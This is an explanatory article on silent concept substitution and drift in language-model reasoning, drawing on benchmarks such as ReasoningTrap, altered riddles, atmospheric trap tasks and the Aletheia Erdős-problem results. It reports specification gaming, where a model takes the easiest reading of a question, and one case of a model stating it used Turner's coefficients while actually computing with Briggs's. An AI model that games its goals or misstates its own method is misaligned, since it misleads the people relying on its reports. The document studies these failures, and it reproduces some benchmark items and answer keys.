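# Silent concept substitution and drift in long chain-of-thought reasoning

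## What is silent concept substitution?

Silent concept substitution is a reasoning error in which someone replaces one concept, condition or question with a related one that doesn't serve the same purpose, without noting the change. For example, someone might set out to learn whether a medicine works better than the existing treatment, but show only that it works better than no treatment. Every statement in the reasoning may be true, but the conclusion doesn't answer the original question.

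People make this error, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models now write out long reasoning before they answer. A reader can check that reasoning line by line and still miss that its subject has changed.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Early models mostly went straight from question to answer. Around 2022, researchers found that models answered many problems better when prompted to think "step by step" and write down intermediate results first. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought.

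A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without any special prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training usually works. The model attempts many problems, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes the kinds of chain that ended in correct answers more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reward depended on the accuracy and format of the output. Such a reward does not grade the intermediate steps, though some developers reward individual steps as well.

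The resulting chains can run to thousands of tokens. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that they can contain tens or hundreds of steps, in which the model may try alternative approaches and return to earlier steps. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose chains outsiders could read, and Marjanović and colleagues divided 400 of its chains into stages. The model first restates the problem, typically ending with a sentence such as "I need to find ...". It then breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer, which it reconsiders, often several times, before committing to a final answer. Because the model puts the problem into its own words before starting work, a word that changes in the restatement can affect everything that follows.

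### The average-speed example

Suppose a car covers 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?

Suppose a car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. Average speed is total distance divided by total time. The first half takes 2 hours and the second takes 1, so the car covers 120 km in 3 hours, and its average speed is 40 km/h. A model might start with "average speed" but, a few lines later, use "the average of the two speeds" instead. It would then add 30 and 60, halve the sum and get 45 km/h. Both the addition and the division are correct, so someone who checked only the calculations would miss the error.

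The wrong answer would be correct if the car had spent equal *times* at the two speeds. But the car spent twice as long at the lower speed, and weighting the speeds by time gives (2 × 30 + 1 × 60) / 3, which is again 40. The substituted concept is valid for a similar problem, so the substitution is easy to make and hard to spot.

Problems of this kind appear in standard tests. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, print one as a sample of the top difficulty level in MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems. A car drives 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The task is to find the return speed. Reading "average rate" as the average of the two speeds gives 30 miles per hour, but the correct answer is 36. At 45 miles per hour, the 240-mile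 round trip takes 5 hours 20 minutes. The outward leg takes 2 hours, which leaves 3 hours 20 minutes for the 120 miles back.

### The logical form

The faulty chain about the first car amounts to a short argument:

1. The car's average speed is 45 km/h.
2. The quantity the question asks for is the car's average speed.
3. So the quantity the question asks for is 45 km/h.

This looks like a valid syllogism, an argument that connects two terms through a third, the middle term, which appears in both premises. Here the middle term is "the car's average speed". Premise 1 is true only if the phrase means the average of the two speeds, and premise 2 is true only if it means total distance divided by total time. If the phrase keeps the same meaning throughout, one of the premises is false. The argument seems to work because the phrase changes meaning between the premises.

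Logicians call this the fallacy of four terms. A syllogism needs exactly three terms, but a middle term used in two senses counts as two, so nothing joins the premises. The usual cause is equivocation, where an argument uses one word in two senses and so looks valid when it isn't.

Counting words will not reveal the fallacy. An argument can switch from "humans" to "people" and stay valid, because in context the two words mean the same. A different switch, just as small on the page, can ruin an inference. *LGMT* (2026), a paper on testing the logic of language models, has a neat case. From "My car has four wheels" it follows that I own a car. Change "car" to "vehicle" in the premise and the conclusion no longer follows, since the vehicle could be a quad bike. (The researchers made that edit themselves, and the model in their example noticed the difference.)

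Cases in which the model drops a condition have the same form, and the phrase that changes meaning is "the problem". The user poses an altered version of a familiar problem, and the model correctly solves the familiar version but treats its answer as a solution to "the problem" the user posed.

The change can happen in a single step, as it does with the car, or gradually over many steps, which is called drift. A chain might first describe a drug as "safe for most healthy adults", then as "safe for adults", and finally as "safe". Each version looks like a harmless abbreviation of the one before, and no single line contains the whole error.

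### What can change

The most obvious thing a model can silently substitute is the meaning of a term. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. They report that it commonly confused different valid readings of technical terms, such as additive and Dirichlet convolution. Both operations combine two sequences of numbers into a third by multiplying entries in pairs and adding up the products. To get the fourth entry, additive convolution uses the pairs of positions that add to 4, such as 1 and 3, while Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs that multiply to 4, such as 1 and 4. A theorem about one need not hold for the other. Aletheia was not given the database's definitions, so some of these cases are wrong guesses at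 an ambiguous word rather than shifts away from a meaning it had already adopted.

A model can change a stated condition without changing the meaning of any term. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered the classic puzzle in which rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence. Their rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence, while a model without long reasoning solved the puzzle correctly. This is a borderline case of silent substitution because the change was visible in the chain, where the reasoning model mentioned the literal reading and dismissed it as trivial without good reason.

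The question itself can be replaced even when all the given facts stay intact. For example, a manager asks whether a new training course *caused* sales to rise, and the reply establishes that sales rose after the course. The reply uses the right course, sales figures and dates, but it answers a question about timing instead of causation.

A change in the standard for success is perhaps the hardest substitution to notice, because the topic stays the same. For example, a user asks for a proof that a formula holds for every whole number, and the model checks the first ten and declares the formula proved. *AI Mathematician* (2025) reports a milder case in an agent for mathematical research. The agent's proofs lacked intermediate steps, and its developers suspected that reinforcement learning was responsible, since it mainly rewards a correct final answer. People who grade the output can lower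 the standard too. Of the 200 Aletheia solutions that Feng and colleagues could definitely mark right or wrong, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) correctly addressed the problem Erdős meant to pose.

These categories overlap. For example, reading "average speed" as "average of the speeds" changes both the meaning of a term and the question. The distinction is still useful in practice because a reader has to check something different for each category: the definitions, the list of givens, the final sentence of the prompt, or what the user would accept as an answer.

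### Errors that look similar

A plain factual or arithmetical mistake doesn't change which question the model is answering. If a model calculates that 60 km at 30 km/h takes 3 hours, it gets a total of 4 hours and an average of 30 km/h, and checking the arithmetic will reveal the error. Jang and colleagues similarly distinguish their rabbit cases from hallucination, in which a model makes up false content, and from prompt brittleness, in which small changes in the form of a prompt make the output unstable.

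An announced change of approach is normal and often helpful. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains are full of "Wait" and "Alternatively". In one simple problem about fabric, the chain returns more than once to the meaning of "half that much" before correctly keeping the original reading. Because the alternatives are written out, a reader can assess them.

A model can silently change a condition of the problem while openly changing its method. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce a long chain about seating eight people at a round table when three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. They use it to illustrate how the model keeps reconsidering its work, but it also contains a clear substitution. The model first treats the three friends as a block and correctly gets 720 arrangements. It then announces a second method, fixing Pierre's seat, and gets 240. Later in the chain, it states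 the assumption that Rosa and Thomas must sit on either side of Pierre, which replaces the original condition with the stricter one that Pierre sits in the middle. This gives one third of the correct total because any of the three friends could sit in the middle. The model detected that its two answers disagreed and considered which was right. If it had started with the second method, it would have had no conflicting number to reveal the error.

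Silent concept substitution also differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written chain does not reflect what produced the answer. A chain can be entirely faithful and still contain a substitution, as when the model averages the two speeds and writes that it is doing so.

Silent concept substitution is different from "concept drift", a data science term for changes in data over time that make a system trained on old data predict less accurately. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's messages misses this year's tricks. In silent substitution, the reasoning shifts while the problem stays the same.

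### A problem without a settled name

Researchers have no agreed name or standard benchmark for silent concept substitution. This partly reflects the state of research on reasoning failures in general, which Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call "fragmented" in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They propose organising this research by type of reasoning and type of failure. Substitution doesn't fit a single category in either grouping, since it can occur in a logic puzzle as easily as in an everyday judgement.

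Several groups have named parts of silent concept substitution. Jang and colleagues use "reasoning rigidity" for cases where a model overrides a stated condition in favour of a familiar solution pattern, and their set of 164 altered problems is among the closest things to a dedicated test. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) examines a similar failure, in which a puzzle's details have changed but the model's solution has not. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses the term "inventive reasoning" for the habit of looking for a clever twist in a riddle that no longer has one. Capable models from the same year can differ widely on these trick-free riddles, with Claude Opus 4.6 answering 30.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%.

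Other terms are broader than "silent concept substitution". *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines a "thinking trap" as an early wrong turn that later steps justify instead of correcting. The paper puts 89% of 484 wrong answers in this category, but the wrong turn can be of any kind, including a slip in algebra. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses the same phrase for a deadlock that comes from too much self-reflection. *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reasoning drift" to mean that a model gets locked into a flawed pattern of reasoning, whether or not a concept has changed.

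General lists of errors spread silent concept substitution across several categories. Yoshida and colleagues manually reviewed 583 MATH problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had got wrong and sorted the errors into 21 classes. Five of these classes could contain substitutions. The matching in the right-hand column is an interpretation and not part of their scheme.

| Error class | Problems | What may have changed |
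|---|---|---|
| Applying an inappropriate theorem | 77 | A condition the theorem requires |
| Ignoring conditions in the problem | 53 | A stated condition |
| Introducing conditions not in the problem | 31 | A stated condition |
| Misinterpreting conditions | 27 | A stated condition or the meaning of a term |
| Confusing concepts with different definitions | 13 | The meaning of a term |

None of the 21 classes specifically covers answering a different question. The counts also don't measure how common substitution is, because a model that overlooks a condition has not necessarily replaced it with another, some problems fall into more than one class, and the researchers capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model.

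The meaning of "drift" varies from paper to paper. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines it as the expected change, from one step to the next, in the probability that the model's current answer is correct. By that definition, an arithmetic slip could produce drift, and a concept substitution that left the answer unharmed would produce none. According to *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), "goal drift" in AI agents, which carry out long tasks with some independence, covers at least two failures with different remedies. In one of them, the agent abandons its own plan. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) uses "visual thinking drift" to mean reasoning that departs from the video it is supposed to describe, such as a claim that a person unplugged a device when the footage never shows it plugged in.

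*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) measures "semantic drift" as embedding distance, which estimates how much two texts differ in meaning by comparing the numerical vectors a model assigns to them. The researchers reworded programming tasks step by step and compared the model's explanations before and after. More than half of the explanations that had drifted far still came with code that passed the original tests, so the wording had changed but the method had not. The opposite happens in the average-speed error, where the phrase "average speed" can appear from the first line to the last while the calculation changes.

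## Do models turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one?

Models often turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, although some of the strongest models of 2026 do it much less than the models of 2025. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a detail of a well-known problem so that the usual solution no longer works, then check whether the model solves the original problem or the changed one. Because the researchers know in advance which problem the model is likely to substitute, they can recognise the substitution even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

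### Famous puzzles made easy

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, built a test of this kind from 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

They can't all become the same colour. That would require the counts of the other two colours to both reach 0, making their difference 0. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can never bring any of them to 0.

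The researchers then changed the 13 to 15. Now the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off until every chameleon is maroon. Models that did well on the hard originals did poorly on easy versions like this one, often reusing steps from the harder solution.

To check whether the models simply couldn't solve the easy versions, the researchers took 64 of the puzzles and kept the easy logic but changed the setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Every model did better on the new settings than on the easy versions that looked like the originals, so the resemblance itself caused at least part of the failure.

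*The Riddle Riddle* also supports this. It tested how well nine models could recite 30 riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking them to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* reports that eleven models scored near-perfectly on 25 classic puzzles but did worse on 149 variants of them.

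### ReasoningTrap

The infertile rabbits mentioned earlier come from ReasoningTrap, the set of 164 altered problems that Jang and colleagues published in May 2025. In Fibonacci's original puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The model changed one adverb to make the rabbits "temporarily infertile", which is a fair description of Fibonacci's newborn rabbits, and so turned the altered problem back into the original.

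Of the set's 84 mathematics problems, 34 come from the AIME, a contest for strong American school students, and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, a selection from the MATH test. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five altered versions of each of 220 originals, 1,100 in all. A stronger model, o4-mini, checked whether each version was consistent and solvable and had a different solution from the original. A person with mathematical training then reviewed the remaining problems.

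The other 80 items are puzzles based on only ten underlying ideas. The researchers changed a premise or dropped a constraint so that the answer became trivial. For example, one puzzle involves a partially full parking garage with infinitely many spaces, so a new car can take an empty one. In the classic version, usually about a hotel, every room is taken and the solver must move the guests along to make room. Where a change left several plausible answers, the researchers added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution".

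Every item comes with two worked solutions, one for the original and one for the altered problem. These make it possible to measure how far a chain of thought has strayed towards the original. The researchers split each chain into paragraphs and used an embedding model to turn every paragraph, and both solutions, into vectors. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

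The value is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are more similar to the original solution than to the altered one:

contamination ratio = (paragraphs closer to the original solution) / (all paragraphs)

If 8 paragraphs in a chain of 20 are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 40%.

The second measure, p-pass@1, aims to separate models that misread the condition from models that register it and then override it. A judge model decides whether each run took in the altered condition, and the score ignores runs that did not:

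p-pass@1 = (runs that registered the condition and answered correctly) / (runs that registered the condition)

### Base models against reasoning models

Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with "base" models, their term for similar models without long reasoning. The table gives p-pass@1 for five of the pairs, with the base model first. In four of these pairs, both scores come from the same model, first with long reasoning switched off and then with it on.

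| Models | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 45.1% / 33.3% | 50.5% / 34.6% | 74.3% / 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, off / on | 46.2% / 24.1% | 55.5% / 27.5% | 74.2% / 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7% / 49.1% | 60.7% / 48.6% | 66.2% / 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off / on | 58.6% / 50.5% | 56.6% / 56.4% | 70.1% / 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off / on | 57.8% / 57.0% | 41.5% / 40.4% | 80.0% / 65.9% |

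The reasoning version scored lower in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied widely. Long reasoning roughly halved both Qwen3 models' scores on the puzzles and made almost no difference to Gemini's. On the mathematics sets, the differences for Claude are too small to be meaningful, given margins of error of roughly 5 to 8 points either way. Qwen3-32B could solve hard problems. With long reasoning on, it scored 75.4% on the original AIME problems and 88.0% on the original MATH500 problems, more than double its scores on the altered ones.

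Accuracy held up as long as the contamination ratio stayed below about 40%, and fell sharply above that. So a model can apparently follow the familiar solution for a while and still answer correctly. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio also tended to rise as the chain went on, which looks like drift. Base models showed no consistent pattern.

Reading the chains, the researchers found three recurring patterns:

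- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may move between them partway through. The rabbit chain is similar.
- **Input distrust:** the model decides that the user made a typing or translation error. One prompt stated outright that "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", and the model took the sentence for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

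Reassuring the model about the problem's wording helps only partly, which suggests that distrust is not the main problem. The researchers tried three hints, based on the three patterns, telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as given. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 33% to between 38% and 45% on the altered AIME problems, and from 35% to between 38% and 47% on the altered MATH500 problems. The best hint made a real improvement, but the model still scored far lower than on the original problems.

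Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens helped more, raising its score on the altered AIME problems to 54%, but its score on the originals fell from 75% to 31%. More reasoning helped o4-mini, whose score on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 39% at low effort to 52% at medium and 53% at high. The main comparison of base and reasoning models lists o4-mini's low-effort score.

### How much does ReasoningTrap prove?

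The set is small, and some of its answers are wrong. One of the six mathematics problems printed as samples asks for the values of x that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2, and the answer key lists x = 3 and x = −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is x = 3.

Another sample uses the letters a to i for the numbers 1 to 9, with a to f standing for six consecutive numbers in any order. The task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The answer key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) equals 1/84, which is smaller. A correct answer to either this problem or the previous one would be marked wrong.

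The p-pass@1 score has a subtler problem, which tends to favour base models. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads only the first 15 paragraphs of a response and looks for steps that resemble the correct solution. A reasoning model may have barely started by then, but a base model may well have finished. If the base model's answer is wrong, the judge can take that as evidence that the model never recognised the condition, and the run then doesn't count towards the score.

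The results suggest that this happened. On the puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave more correct answers than its base counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (38.4% against 30.2%). By p-pass@1, the base model was slightly ahead (40.9% against 39.1%). The judge had discarded 27% of the base model's runs, nearly all of them wrong, but only 2% of QwQ's. Satori-7B is an extreme case. It answered only 5% of the altered AIME problems correctly but scored 53% by p-pass@1, because the judge had discarded 94% of its runs.

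The Qwen3 result holds despite this objection. Across all runs, long reasoning still cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles from 67.7% to 37.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73.3% to 52.8%. But the data don't support a general rule that training a model to reason makes it rigid.

The contamination ratio also calls for caution. An embedding largely reflects what a paragraph is about, so a paragraph such as "this looks like the Fibonacci puzzle, but these rabbits can't breed" might sit closer to the Fibonacci solution even though the model is rejecting that solution. The ratio counts a paragraph in full even when the two similarities are nearly equal. Its link with accuracy is partly built in, since a chain that reaches the right answer will resemble the solution that contains it. The 40% figure still has some value, but it is a correlation in one dataset, and there is no reason to expect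 the same threshold elsewhere.

Not all of these substitutions are silent. A model that calls a condition a typo has disclosed the change to anyone who reads the chain, unlike one that drops an instruction without comment. The headline scores don't distinguish between these cases, so they measure how often models fail on altered problems, but not how often models change the problem without saying so.

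### Traps in environmental science

A model's wrong answer can also reveal a substitution. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build 67 trap tasks from textbook problems, mostly about the atmosphere. Each trap changes one detail so that the usual method gives a specific wrong answer. The researchers programmed the usual method to compute that wrong answer, then checked whether the models' answers matched it to within 2%. The models had to answer by writing code, which the researchers ran, so slips in mental arithmetic could not affect the results.

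One trap concerns two balls on a frictionless surface, pushed straight at each other. The Earth's rotation deflects both balls slightly, and the task is to find the speed at which they just miss. Let d be the diameter of each ball, S the distance between their centres and f a number for the strength of the deflection at that latitude. The usual approximation and the exact answer are:

usual method: v = f × S² / (4d)

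exact answer: v = f × (S² − d²) / (4d)

If the balls start metres apart, d² is so small compared with S² that the two formulas agree. In the trap problem, the balls are 4 cm wide and start only 8 cm apart, so the usual method gives a speed one third too high. Nine model configurations tried the problem three times each. Of the 27 runs, 18 gave the predicted wrong answer and 5 were correct.

Another trap depends on the meaning of a word. The original problem mentions an "east wind", which blows *from* the east. The altered version has an "eastward wind", which blows *towards* the east, so the air gets colder instead of warmer. In 8 of the 27 runs, the models gave the answer for an east wind.

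The trap closest to silent concept substitution involves a formula that needs the flow of heat at the ground. The problem instead gives the average flow through a layer of air and the fact that the flow falls steadily to zero at the top, so the value at the ground is twice the average. Ran and colleagues found code in which the comments correctly described the input as a layer average, but the calculation used it as the value at the ground. Six of the 27 runs returned the predicted wrong answer.

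Across all nine configurations, the models did worst on "regime-boundary" traps, like the one with the balls, where a changed condition makes a familiar approximation invalid. They solved 42% of these, compared with 63% of traps that depended on a geometric detail and 87% of those where the mistake was using the wrong kind of average.

Some failures occur because the model is weak at physics. To exclude these, the researchers also calculated how often each model failed a trap when it had solved the unaltered problem, a rate they call the "Trap Gap".

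| Model | Trap Gap without reasoning | Trap Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 36% | 29% |

Here reasoning narrowed the gap for every model but didn't close it, whereas in ReasoningTrap it mostly made performance worse. The difference is probably due to the problems as much as the models. ReasoningTrap's puzzles become trivial once altered, so extra reasoning can help little and creates many chances for error. Many of the atmospheric traps, however, need a more careful calculation than the original problems did. The models tested here are also about a year newer.

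The low figures for the best models may understate their susceptibility, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and a trap entered the set only if a leading model could solve it, which favours the strongest models. The models weren't just reproducing textbook answers, though. Their accuracy barely changed when the researchers used different numbers or reworded a problem without altering its physics, but it fell when a changed condition made the usual method invalid.

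A silent substitution also occurred outside the trap set, in a problem about how a plume of smoke spreads. The prompt required Turner's set of coefficients. GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, stated that it was using them but calculated with a different set, published by Briggs. Although the model misstated its method, the researchers left this problem out of their main statistics because both sets are fits to the same charts, so a different number isn't necessarily bad physics.

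### Has the failure shrunk in newer models?

No one appears to have rerun ReasoningTrap on the strongest models of 2026. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used it on three small open models of up to 7 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about frontier models. The best direct comparison across model generations is *The Riddle Riddle*, which tested older and newer models on the same altered riddles.

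| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

The failure nearly disappeared in Google's newer model, but OpenAI's newer model did no better than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models on the original riddles and lowest on the altered ones. The models all answered without extended reasoning and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so these results don't conflict with GPT-5.5's small Trap Gap, and they don't show how the same models would do on the riddles with extended reasoning.

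Results on medical cases are less encouraging for the models of 2025. *MedEinst* (2026) is named after the Einstellung effect, the human tendency to stick with a known method. It tests whether models keep a familiar diagnosis after a case has changed in a way that should rule it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro had better baseline accuracy than less capable models but made this mistake more often, at a rate of 60.9%. The study found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and how well it avoided the mistake.

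Newer models also apply familiar templates when the test wasn't designed to suggest one. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on unfamiliar video games that come without instructions. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff used AI tools to review 160 recorded attempts and checked the findings by hand. The models repeatedly explained new games as versions of Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and other classics, then wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. This isn't a clean test of substitution, because players have to guess the rules and the games state no conditions for a model to override.

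Later models have become very good at ordinary riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 193 unaltered puzzles, 75 of them riddles. At least one model solved each riddle, except for three that no model solved. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored almost perfectly on ordinary riddles, and it still failed more than two thirds of the time when riddles were changed to remove the trick.

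## Do models answer an easier question than the one asked?

Models sometimes answer an easier question than the one asked, but they also add difficulties that aren't there. In the experiments on altered puzzles, researchers changed a famous problem and checked whether the model answered the original instead. Models also switch to easier questions when nobody has designed the problem to mislead them, as with open mathematical problems whose wording allows more than one reading and everyday requests that leave something obvious unsaid.

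### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems mentioned earlier. The agent returned 212 answers that had passed its own checking step, and a team of mathematicians graded them. Feng and colleagues report that the graders marked 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows:

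| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of Aletheia's technically correct solutions were to the wrong problem, often a trivial one.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe a pattern behind these figures. When a question was ambiguous, the model tended to misread it in the way that was "easiest to answer", even if a human expert would have seen that this wasn't the intended meaning. They compare this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera.

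The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it, because many of the questions were flawed. Some were too easy as written because the database, or Erdős himself, had left something out or copied it wrongly. (The mistake in problem 75 was in one of Erdős's own papers.) More often, the questions lacked definitions, as described earlier, and a person who saw only the bare problem might also have guessed wrong. Feng and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 answers were due to each cause.

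Looking only at correct solutions also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose an agent faces 100 problems, each with an easy reading and a hard one, and picks a reading by tossing a coin. It reads 50 problems each way, and solves 40 of those it reads the easy way but only 2 of those it reads the hard way. Then 40 of its 42 correct solutions answer the easy question, although it had no preference for easy questions. To demonstrate a preference, researchers would need to record which reading the agent chose for every ambiguous problem, including those it failed to solve.

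The grades also apply to finished answers, so they don't show whether Aletheia started with the intended reading and drifted away from it or misread the problem from the start. The model used in this run was substantially weaker than the one DeepMind had by January 2026.

### Newer evidence from mathematics

A July 2026 test of an agent called ProofCouncil found the same error, though in only two answers. The agent attempted open problems posed by members of the mathematics department at ETH Zurich, who then reviewed the answers to their own problems. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the two answers correctly solved easier versions of the stated problems, and misinterpretation is a significant failure mode. This is a better test of intent than the Erdős run because the people who posed the problems can say what they meant.

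No comparable count exists yet for the largest release of AI-written mathematics, the 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI posted in October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a wrong sign, an ordinary mistake rather than a substitution.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A special case is an easier question, but the substitution isn't silent if the paper labels it as a special case.

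A month after the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported on the 290 results that came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, so these are gaps between papers and their code, not misread problems. Xena saw no reason to expect mismatches in the other statements, but noted that nobody had checked them systematically.

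### The car-wash question

A question about a car wash spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. When the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

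The user wants to get a car washed, but the model works out the best way to travel 50 metres. Psychologists call a similar habit in people attribute substitution. In the case of the infertile rabbits, the model overrode a condition in the prompt. Here, the prompt doesn't state that the car must be at the car wash, so the model has to infer this from the user's goal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even a correct answer is ambiguous evidence. A model might answer "drive" because it took into account that the car must be there, or because "drive" is its usual answer to questions about walking or driving. Changing the errand separates these explanations. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home and walking makes more sense, so only a model that took the car into account will change its answer.

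Li and colleagues ran three experiments with minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact. Each experiment had a different balance between precision and breadth.

### How distance affects the answer

The most precise experiment measured how strongly a model leaned towards each answer. It used seven models that anyone can download, because these give access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words. The researchers started each model's reply with "Final:" and compared the two words that could follow:

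s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when "walk" is more probable than "drive" and negative when it is less probable. At a score of 2.3, "walk" is about ten times as probable.

Six of the seven models favoured walking for all six wordings of the car-wash question. The researchers also asked about filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across all three situations, those six models favoured the correct answer in only 9 of 108 prompts. The tyre question is a doubtful test because the researchers count driving as correct, although their list of hidden constraints includes not driving on a flat tyre.

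Next, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer depends on distance. If the decision depended on the need for the car, the car-wash score would be negative and the same at every distance. The table gives results for four of the models. The last two columns show the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

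| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's preference for walking is 4.9 points for the car wash, 3.5 points weaker than for coffee. The errand therefore affects the answer, but not enough to change it. By 2 kilometres, the preference for walking has weakened enough that the model chooses driving. It reaches the correct answer there because the car wash is far away, even though the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance.

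The researchers conclude that the constraint influences the decision but does not determine it. The constraint moves the score towards driving, the short distance moves it towards walking, and the larger effect decides the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. Its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. Someone who saw only its answers to the car-wash question would have thought it understood the constraint. In the broader test described below, it answered only 32% of car-wash-type questions correctly, the second-worst result of 14 models.

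The car-wash score changes with distance, which suggests that the constraint doesn't govern the decision. The evidence that the constraint adds a fixed shift is weaker. The researchers cite correlations of at least 0.80 between the car-wash-type and coffee curves, but two scores that both fall with distance will usually correlate. The size of the shift also varies. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 points at 10 metres and 4.9 points on average.

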